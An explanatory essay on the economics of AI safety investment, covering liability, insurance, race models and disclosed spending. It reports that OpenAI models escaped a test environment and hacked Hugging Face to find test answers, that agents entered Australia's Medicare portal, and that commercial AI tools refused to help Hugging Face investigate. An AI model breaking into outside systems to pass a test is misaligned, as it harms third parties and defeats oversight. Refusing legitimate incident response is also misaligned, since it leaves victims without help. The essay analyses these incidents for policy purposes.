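Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count harm to third parties among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. Their review, written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts, recommends no particular policies. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. For example, someone may use an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. The researchers conclude that companies may have too little incentive to fund research that would reduce such harm, but they don't estimate the shortfall.

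The law could make the companies pay these costs, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing liability rules suit AI. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a pensioner's savings to a fraudster. The fault could lie with the developer that trained the model, the firm that built the banking software around it, the bank, or the employee who gave the instruction. To prove the developer was at fault, the pensioner may need design and testing records that the developer keeps private.

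### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Even if the law worked perfectly and a developer had to compensate every victim, its shareholders could lose only what they had invested. If the damages exceed what the company is worth, it goes bankrupt and the victims don't receive the rest. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company that could not pay for all the harm from an accident has too little reason to prevent it.

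Take a developer worth $1 trillion that has a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so removing the risk is worth $10 billion to society. The owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so removing the risk is worth at most $1 billion to them. In general, if an accident has probability p and does harm H, and the company is worth W, the owners' expected loss is

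p × min(H, W),

where min means the smaller of the two. A research project that cost $3 billion and removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off and the owners $2 billion worse off.

| What the research does | Worth to society | Worth to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves the chance of the accident | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cuts the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion | $8 billion | Nothing |

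The owners gain nothing in the last case because the company goes bankrupt either way. Research on containing an accident, such as work on shutting down runaway agents within minutes, has no value to them unless it brings the harm below $1 trillion.

A market value of $1 trillion already includes the future profits investors expect, so losing those profits doesn't add to the owners' loss. The risk of bankruptcy makes prevention slightly cheaper for the owners, because if the company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to the victims. But with a 1-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of prevention still costs the owners 99.9 cents.

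In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental damage, but he doubts that it is the main problem with large AI developers' incentives. (He works for a company that insures AI systems, though it did not fund the paper.) He asked which developers would be bankrupted by a $20 billion liability, about the most commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from around mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. The conclusion surprised him because he had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem.

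OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since then, which strengthens his conclusion for a $20 billion accident. The conclusion does not extend to a $10 trillion accident, because no company could pay for one. If courts held them liable, the largest developers could therefore have a full financial incentive to prevent accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, but only a fraction of the full incentive to prevent the worst ones.

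### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Trout's examples of accidents that harm outsiders include an AI model that gets onto other servers while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes. About seven months after he wrote this, something similar happened on a smaller scale. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped a testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

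Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the breach. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish malicious activity from a legitimate investigation. The company instead used an open model from the developer Z.ai to review more than 17,000 actions. Safeguards that other companies had added to protect the public therefore made the victim's work harder.

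Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which researchers could use to develop better defences. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) describes an interview in early August in which Delangue said the talks were going well. He added that Hugging Face, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with a large AI developer.

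Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so the full $100 million would be about 0.03% of that. OpenAI also lost time, since it paused some of its training for two weeks in August. The victim did not want to sue, but OpenAI could have paid for the damage many times over, so the judgment-proof problem played no part in this case.

Hugging Face is at least part of the AI industry and has engineers who can investigate an attack. In June, a developer's agents had entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People who rely on such a portal are complete outsiders, and a single patient is much less able than Hugging Face to find out what happened or demand anything from a developer.

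It is unclear to what extent research would have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safety restrictions, and Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment. If they are right, more careful engineering would have prevented the breach. But research on controlling misaligned models could limit the harm when people make such mistakes, and research on why models look for a way round a test they cannot pass might help too. Developers have commercial reasons to fund both, because few businesses want an agent that might break into another company's computers to finish a task. The interests of customers and outsiders overlap more in preventing such breaches than in preventing epidemics.

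### Owners and staff as victims

The people who own and run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. This adds very little to their incentive to prevent the $10 trillion accident, because the harm would be only $1,250 each if spread evenly over 8 billion people.

A firm's owners and staff have a much stronger motive to prevent a catastrophe if it could kill them too, but their stake is still small compared with everyone else's. Suppose that 10,000 owners and staff would each pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $100 million. If everyone else on Earth would pay only $100 each to escape the same risk, they would together pay about $800 billion.

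A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on nearly all of them in a $10 trillion disaster, so it should want more safety than a founder whose wealth is mostly in the AI company. People also care about strangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Concern for the public may well have been part of the reason, along with fear of regulation.

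Trout gives reasons not to rely on such motives. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to build the most powerful agents fastest. He also argues that the industry's leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race to human-level AI will decide humanity's fate. That belief may lead them to respond to danger by speeding up.

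### A shared reputation

One AI developer's accident could damage the whole industry's prospects. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. AI companies have reason to fear a similar reaction. An accident can also prompt another developer to check its own systems. Delangue pointed out that Anthropic had carried out an internal review after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach.

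Each developer, however, counts only its own share of the loss. Suppose four developers are worth $1 trillion each, and the $10 trillion accident would wipe out all of them. If they acted as one company, removing the 1-in-1,000 risk would be worth $4 billion to them, which is four times what it is worth to any one of them but less than half of what it is worth to society.

American nuclear operators did learn to act together. They came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", and after Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on the worst performers. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, helped by a federal regulator that could take away a plant's licence. A 1975 change in the law had already made operators share the cost of any very large accident, with payment due afterwards,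 but this had not been enough to make them organise before Three Mile Island.

A shared reputation can also encourage concealment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court. AI developers that wanted to protect their industry's reputation could fund safety research, but they could also keep quiet about accidents, which costs less.

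### What courts and regulators can recover

Hugging Face did not sue, but a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group filed its suit in California on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and alleges that the company switched off safeguards against hacking and gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A 2025 California law may help the group because it stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

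An order of this kind, like safety regulation, avoids the judgment-proof problem because it applies before the next accident and does not depend on what the company could pay. But a judge or regulator has to know which precautions to demand, and for the most serious risks that knowledge often does not exist yet. A rule can still give developers a reason to look for it, just as a duty to run filters gives them a reason to make filters cheaper.

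In July 2026 a judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, after an earlier ruling that fair use did not excuse its use of pirated books. Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026) puts the payment at roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It predicts that AI companies will respond by buying more licensed material, which would mean that liability had changed their behavior.

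The authors had several advantages that victims of an AI accident may lack. Few of them would have gone to court alone over $3,000, but a class action combined their claims. They had a list of the pirated books. Copyright law also sets a minimum payment for each work, so they did not have to prove how much each copy had cost them. Someone whose medical records an AI agent has read may not know it, and would struggle to estimate the damage in dollars.

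Liability therefore works best for harm that is large enough to be worth suing over, small enough for the company to pay, and easy to trace. Governments can weaken liability for the largest accidents by helping the company. Trout notes that they cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail, and that they can help less obviously than with a bailout, through means such as cheap loans, contracts or emergency services. Any such help would leave the owners in the example with less than $1 trillion to lose.

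### When insurers would pay for safety research

An insurer that has to pay for accidents saves money when there are fewer of them. It can charge safer developers less, refuse to cover careless ones, or fund safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Three insurers had about 80% of the market, so they could organise more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

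Insurance could also reduce the spillover problem. Trout distinguishes small improvements to methods such as RLHF from exploratory research, which costs a lot up front and tends to benefit the whole industry. Competition makes that cost harder to recover because each company has fewer sales to spread it over. As with research on cheaper filters, developers may therefore all gain from a project that none would fund alone. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, could make them share the cost. If every leading developer had to join the same one, they would in effect be partners in a joint research programme.

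Under ordinary conditions, insurers would probably do much less. Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most everyday losses from AI, such as false statements by chatbots, but those policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and radiological harm. Insurers entering a new market like to sell small policies and wait to learn from claims how large the risk is. If one insurer pays to make a developer safer, another can then offer that developer a lower premium and take the business.

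The legal standard also matters. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care, which in practice often means less care than others in the industry take. An insurer that covered the whole industry under a negligence rule might therefore avoid research that raised the normal standard of care, because its policyholders would then be liable more often. Insurers have also sometimes found it cheaper to help clients avoid lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents.

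Some research would go unfunded even with a good insurer and strict liability. Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their policyholders' existing products, which excludes most work on safety by design. He thinks AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability would get more money. Insurers also struggle to reduce losses from deliberate crime, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction.

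He therefore proposes that governments require the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for about $2 billion or more each. The developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. He expects insurers would not sell such large policies voluntarily, so the developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would have to make insurers form a pool.

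Such a policy would do little about a $10 trillion accident. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for much smaller policies. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Research that removed the risk would save the owners at most that premium, which would raise its value to them from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, still far below its $10 billion value to society. The requirement could have much more effect on accidents that cost a few billion dollars, especially at start-ups that could not pay for them.

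For disasters too large to insure commercially, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a risk-based premium and spend some of the money on safety. The premium would work like Pigou's tax. In the example it would be $10 billion a year, which a company worth $1 trillion could probably pay, and the company would save that whole amount by removing the risk. But the premium would be hard to set, because the industry has had no catastrophe from which to estimate the risk. If the chance of the accident could be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the right premium could be anything from $100 billion to $100 million.

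## Models of safety investment by competing developers

Even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Competition can make this shortfall larger or smaller, because the safety a developer chooses then depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such situations as games with players, choices and payoffs. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. Published models of AI development have opposite results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how safety affects the company that pays for it.

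### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability c, which determines how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

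For each team, winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks even a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so it overtakes if es is greater than Δ. The most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore

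s = Δ / e,

or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, anywhere from 0 to μ. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), so if μ is no larger than e, the average risk is

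1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The race leaves the teams themselves worse off. If two teams could both commit to full safety, each would have an even chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with about 0.08 in the race.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues report the surprising result that the danger increases when teams know more about each other. This can happen because a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, only slightly raises its chance of winning by cutting safety, and it makes victory less valuable in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(ne), which is 0.25 in the two-team example, giving a risk of 75% rather than 83%.

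In this model, safety only slows a team down. No customer pays for it, and the alignment tax is always positive. The danger comes from how much better winning is than losing, rather than from harm to outsiders, because the teams bear the disaster in full and the model includes no one else.

Bova and colleagues therefore examine a windfall clause, under which all the teams promise to give away a share of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the example with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the winner gives 80% of its profits to outside causes, an outcome the teams regard as only a quarter as bad as a disaster. Enmity then effectively falls to 0.125, and the leader raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.64 even though it gives most of the prize away, and the second team also gains. The clause takes effect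 only if every team signs, and the winner has to keep its promise when it may be powerful enough to break it.

### Dividing computing power between safety and performance

Developers don't simply choose a speed. They buy computing power and decide how to use it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this decision. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and uses an amount Xp for performance and Xs for safety, which produce

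p = B·Xp^β and s = A·Xs^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves the results. The key parameter is θ, which is positive if a more capable system is harder to make safe and negative if better performance helps with safety.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). If none of them causes one, the winner gets a prize of 1. If any of them does, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. All of them pay for their computing power either way.

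These payoffs create a simple public-good problem. With n identical developers, each has a 1/n chance of the prize, so a small increase in the probability of safety is worth 1/n + d per unit of probability to one developer and n times as much to all of them together. Each developer therefore counts only 1/n of the industry's gain, which excludes any benefit to the public. If limited liability caps d, developers count even less of a disaster's total harm.

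Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values. Their results held in every case they tried but are not proven. When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β.

This is because safety can rise or fall when a developer scales up. If a developer multiplies both uses of computing power by c, its s is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so that s is 9. If θ is 1.5, doubling both uses lowers s to 7.6 and the chance to 88%. If θ is 0.5, it raises s to 10.7 and the chance to 91%. Cheap computing power is therefore dangerous only if the difficulty of making systems safe grows quickly with their performance.

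In the same model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed, so the leader gains nothing from further performance once it is sure to win. A moderate subsidy can do harm by encouraging the recipient or its rivals to compete harder. Even a subsidy to the more safety-conscious developer often reduces safety, unless its rivals are far more complacent. Governments therefore can't assume that giving a careful company cheap computing power will lead to more safety research.

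Splitting the industry among more companies has a similar effect to narrowing the leader's advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which such a split shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

### When cheaper safety buys more performance

Earlier sections treated research that makes safeguards cheaper as good for everyone. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model in which such research does not always benefit everyone. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

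The explanation is risk compensation. A cyclist with a helmet may ride faster, which offsets part of the protection. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that helped turn the model into a web app, points out that AI companies have an additional reason to take more risk when safety improves, because doing so can help them outcompete their rivals.

A simplified version shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two developers each choose a performance level p. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability kp. Safety research lowers k. The developer gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is

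p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − k·p₁).

Each developer raises its performance, p, until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. If k is the risk per unit of performance, the chance of disaster is kp. With identical developers, each stops at kp = 1/3, whatever k is. If k is 1/30, each chooses a performance level of 10. If a breakthrough halves k, each chooses 20, and the chance of disaster is still one in three.

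The result changes if performance has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 25, developers reach it when k falls below 1/75 and can't use further safety gains to compete. At k = 1/150, the risk is down to one in six. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already building the most capable systems they can.

In the simplified version, neither developer gains if both get the breakthrough that halves k, since each still has an expected payoff of 1/3. If only one has it, that developer's expected payoff rises to 0.43 and its rival's falls to 0.25, while the risk of disaster barely changes, from 33% to 32%. The developer would have a commercial reason to do the research and keep it secret, but nearly all its gain would come at its rival's expense. Safety research can therefore bring a developer a large private return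 while barely reducing risk.

In Trager and colleagues' model, making safety cheaper can raise total risk, but only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the contest takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It is much more plausible that developers would take more risks and offset only part of the safety gain. For example, a developer with better safeguards against misuse might release a model it would otherwise have withheld, but the public could still be safer overall.

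Faster safety research can also fail to stop a race because of what firms expect of each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and the danger of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond that level. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back together. But for some levels of danger there are two equilibria, one in which both firms hold back and another in which both race. Even safety research that advances almost as fast as AI doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, because each firm still races if it expects the other to.

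### A provider and the firms it supplies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which buyers pay for safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is then fined or its reputation suffers. The provider bears none of the losses from these accidents.

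The provider moves first and chooses an amount of safety work, n. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety work of its own, k, and decides how much to produce. All of them maximise profit. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with perfect safety training, and b is the extra cost of accidents with no additional safety work. The number β measures how quickly safety work reduces accidents. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general work carries over to a firm's particular task. A unit of safety work costs each firm λ and the provider λₚ. The value n = 1 is the model's initial safety, which costs nothing extra.

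**The firms.** Each firm adds safety work until its total, k + n^ρ, reaches

kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A is the profit it gains when its unit cost falls by 1. Take four firms, so m = 4, and let the substitutability of their products, γ, be 0.8. (At 0 the products would be unrelated, and at 1 they would be identical.) Measured relative to the firm's normal sales,

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))) = 7.2 / 5.28 = 1.364.

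Much of that gain is business stealing, which lowers the profit of each of the other three firms by 0.303. The four firms together gain 1.364 − 3 × 0.303 = 0.455, a third as much. With β = 1, the safety level is proportional to the square root of A, so each firm chooses √3, or about 1.7, times the level that would maximise the industry's profit. This comparison assumes that the provider does no safety work and that the industry's best level is at least 1, the safety the model starts with.

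The comparison so far counts only the industry's profits, but lower costs also reduce prices, which benefits consumers. Including that benefit, the figure to compare with 1.364 is 1.227, and the firms exceed the best level by only 5%. Tsoy shows that firms exceed this wider optimum whenever γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. The expression equals 2.72 for the four firms here, but it would be 1.44 if there were only two, and they would fall about 6% short of the optimum.

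A safer model saves the firms work, so they are willing to pay the provider more for it. Each unit the provider adds to n^ρ lets each of the four firms do one less unit of work and save λ, for a total saving of 4λ.

With equal bargaining power, each firm gives up half of what it gains from using the model. But the provider receives less than half, because it charges per token (a token is a fragment of text, the usual unit of sale). A higher price per token raises the cost of everything the firm sells, so it loses customers to its competitors. Paying the provider $1 more costs the firm about $1.36 in profit. The provider therefore receives

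0.5 / 1.364 = 0.367,

or about 37% of the industry's marginal gain.

With ρ = 0.5, the provider's best choice and the industry's are

n = (4 × 0.367 × 0.5 × λ/λₚ)² and n = (4 × 0.5 × λ/λₚ)².

The provider does 0.367², or about 13%, of the safety work that would be best for the industry. This contributes 37% as much to the firms' safety as the best amount would, because the returns to the work diminish.

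Two conditions have to hold. First, λ/λₚ must be above 1.36, meaning that a unit of safety work costs a firm more than 1.36 times what it costs the provider. Otherwise the provider does none. Second, kₘ must be greater than 2λ/λₚ, or the firms won't want to add their own work when the provider does the best amount. Both hold if a unit costs the provider 1 and each firm 3, and the firms want a total safety level of 10.

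| | Market outcome | Best provider choice for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety work, n | 4.84 | 36 |
| What it contributes to each firm's safety, √n | 2.2 | 6 |
| What each firm adds | 7.8 | 4 |
| Each firm's total safety | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of safety work for the provider and all four firms | 97.4 | 83.0 |

The provider's underinvestment costs the industry money but does not reduce safety, because the firms do the remaining work themselves. They do the same work four times when the provider could have done more of it once. If the provider charged a subscription instead, it would receive the full 50%, and its safety work would rise from 4.84 to 9.

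Tsoy's formulas are also approximations that hold only if AI does not disrupt the firms' market. In this example, the accident penalty b plus the model's cost advantage must be far below a third of a firm's potential margin. That margin is the highest price any consumer would pay minus the cost of supplying a unit. A margin of 0.6, an accident penalty of 0.01 and a cost advantage of 0.02 meet this condition. With these values, a market of about 161,000 consumers gives the firms' safety level of 10, and the provider and the firms all profit from the model.

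If the firms find safety work so expensive that they leave all of it to the provider, safety does depend on the provider. With the same four firms, the provider does about 7% more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because the firms will pay for an advantage over each other. But it does 45% less than would be best when consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted. Whether the provider underinvests therefore depends on whose gains are included and on whether its customers can do the work themselves.

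### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and restricts the model to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training. Every accident costs the firm money, but never more than it can pay. He also assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful. These assumptions fit a travel agency's chatbot much better than an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic.

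The main results also leave out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for, though Tsoy shows in an appendix how to add it. In the four-firm example, if safety work can remove nearly all the harm, the firms do too much of it only when the uncompensated harm from an accident is below about 14% of what the accident costs the firm. If the uncompensated harm equals the firm's own cost, they provide about 78% of the best level. If some harm remains however much safety work anyone does, the best level could be lower, because making the product safer and cheaper would increase sales and spread that harm more widely.

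The model has only one provider, so it contains no race between developers. Tsoy sketches what would happen with several providers. Firms could threaten to switch providers, which would lower the fees, but the providers would do the same amount of safety work. This result holds only if switching is difficult. If it were easy, competition would eliminate the providers' profits and drive them out of the market. The sketch doesn't include a rush to release the best model first, which drives the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

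Making the provider liable would not necessarily increase safety. If a government shifted some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and everyone would do as much safety work as before. New liability could increase safety, but it would also make the business less profitable. The firms would all gain if the provider did more safety work, but they cannot arrange to pay for it. Tsoy thinks a subsidy for the provider could solve this problem.

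### When one company's safety work replaces another's

The travel agencies reduce their own safety work by one unit for every unit the provider contributes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such substitution can cause a safety rule to reduce safety.

The two players are a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

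Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, the amount at which its marginal cost equals its half of the added revenue. The total is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If they could coordinate, each would add 0.5, for a total of 1, and earn 0.25. The market therefore provides half the safety the two companies would choose together, even though customers pay for every unit, because each company receives only half the revenue from the safety it adds.

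Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the market already provides. The generalist can then stop doing safety work and let the specialist meet the requirement. It keeps half the revenue, 0.2, and has no costs, so it earns more than its previous profit of 0.1875. The specialist does all the safety work for a profit of 0.04 and stops at 0.4, so safety falls by a fifth.

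Rules for both companies avoid this. If the government requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, they act as they would if they could coordinate, and both earn more than without regulation. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device. This benefit may explain why some companies ask for regulation that also applies to their business partners.

Tsoy's model does not have this problem. A minimum below the level the firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's safety work. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having simpler costs and lacking competition and direct bargaining. The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. Laufer's generalist decides how much safety work to do after securing its share of the revenue, while Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing the safety work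 and would get less for a less safe model.

### How people choose in race experiments

In all these models except *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies choose once or in a fixed order, and all the models assume that companies calculate carefully. Real developers can watch each other and react. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many steps. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance at normal speed. Unsafe teams avoid that expense and advance faster, but each unsafe team risks a setback that affects only itself.

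*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a similar game. Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff but increased their own risk of a setback. A player who was one step behind could catch up in two rounds by choosing Unsafe, as long as the other player kept choosing Safe. Players did not know how many rounds there would be.

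People were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind or when their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The researchers concluded that willingness to take risks does not by itself explain unsafe choices. They reproduced the main patterns with four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

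In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a large lead makes disaster less likely because the leader can be careful and still win. The second team takes more risk than the leader, but this does no harm because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A large lead offers less protection if the second team's system can also cause one, as in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model. A system can do damage without winning a race or even reaching the market, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

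The experiment provides less evidence about harm to others, because an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. Participants therefore had the full incentive to avoid accidents, and some still chose Unsafe. People might be more careful if their choices could also hurt others, or less careful if others would suffer the harm instead of them. Two people playing for modest stakes are also very different from a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars to lose.

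### Which assumptions produce too little safety

| Who pays for safety | What it does for them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race | Slows them down | Too little, even for the teams |
| Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model | Lowers a risk they all share, but leaves less for performance | Too little, since each counts only its own share of the gain |
| Developers in Trager and colleagues' model | Lets them build more capable systems at the same risk | Cheaper safety may reduce risk only slightly |
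| Tsoy's firms | Cuts their costs and wins customers from rivals | Too much for the industry, but possibly too little if accidents harm others |
| Tsoy's provider | Raises the fees it can charge | Often too little provider work, but no less safety if the firms make up the difference |
| Laufer and colleagues' companies | Brings in revenue that they have to share | Too little, even for the companies |

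Competition increases safety if a safer product wins customers and the company that sells it pays for most accidents. Tsoy's result for the travel agencies rests on these assumptions, which describe everyday reliability fairly well. Competition reduces safety if safety work hurts a company's chances of winning by taking time or lowering performance, and if an accident would also hurt its competitors. These conditions better describe safeguards against a catastrophe, and the resulting shortfall in safety grows with the number of companies and the value of coming first.

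Earning revenue from safety does not guarantee that companies provide the right amount of it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for all the safety they get, but the two companies still provide half of what would maximise their joint profit. As Samuelson's condition would suggest, whether they provide the right amount depends on how much of the gain from the last unit of safety goes to the company that funds it. In Tsoy's model, firms can even receive more than the industry's whole gain, because some of their reward comes from customers they take from each other.

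None of these models is a good guide to the size of the shortfall in AI safety research. They use mathematical forms chosen largely for convenience, and nobody has measured quantities such as enmity or θ for real developers. Most of the models also treat safety as something a developer buys for its own systems, not as knowledge that competitors can copy. The provider in Tsoy's model comes closest to producing shared knowledge, since it does the work once and all its customers benefit, but it can charge them for access. A developer that publishes a safety method can't charge its competitors, so it would capture a smaller share of their gain than the provider's 37%.

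## What developers spend on safety: money, staff and computing power

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, and the figures they do publish rarely separate safety research from product work. Even complete accounts wouldn't show whether safety research is underprovided, because that depends on how much the next dollar of research is worth.

### What developers disclose

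The most direct attempt to count safety researchers is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies and asked them in a survey roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers worked on technical safety. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking the model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

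Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public, and outsiders learned much more about its finances as a result. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. The second figure covers both developing models and running them for customers, so it doesn't show how much computing power safety research receives.

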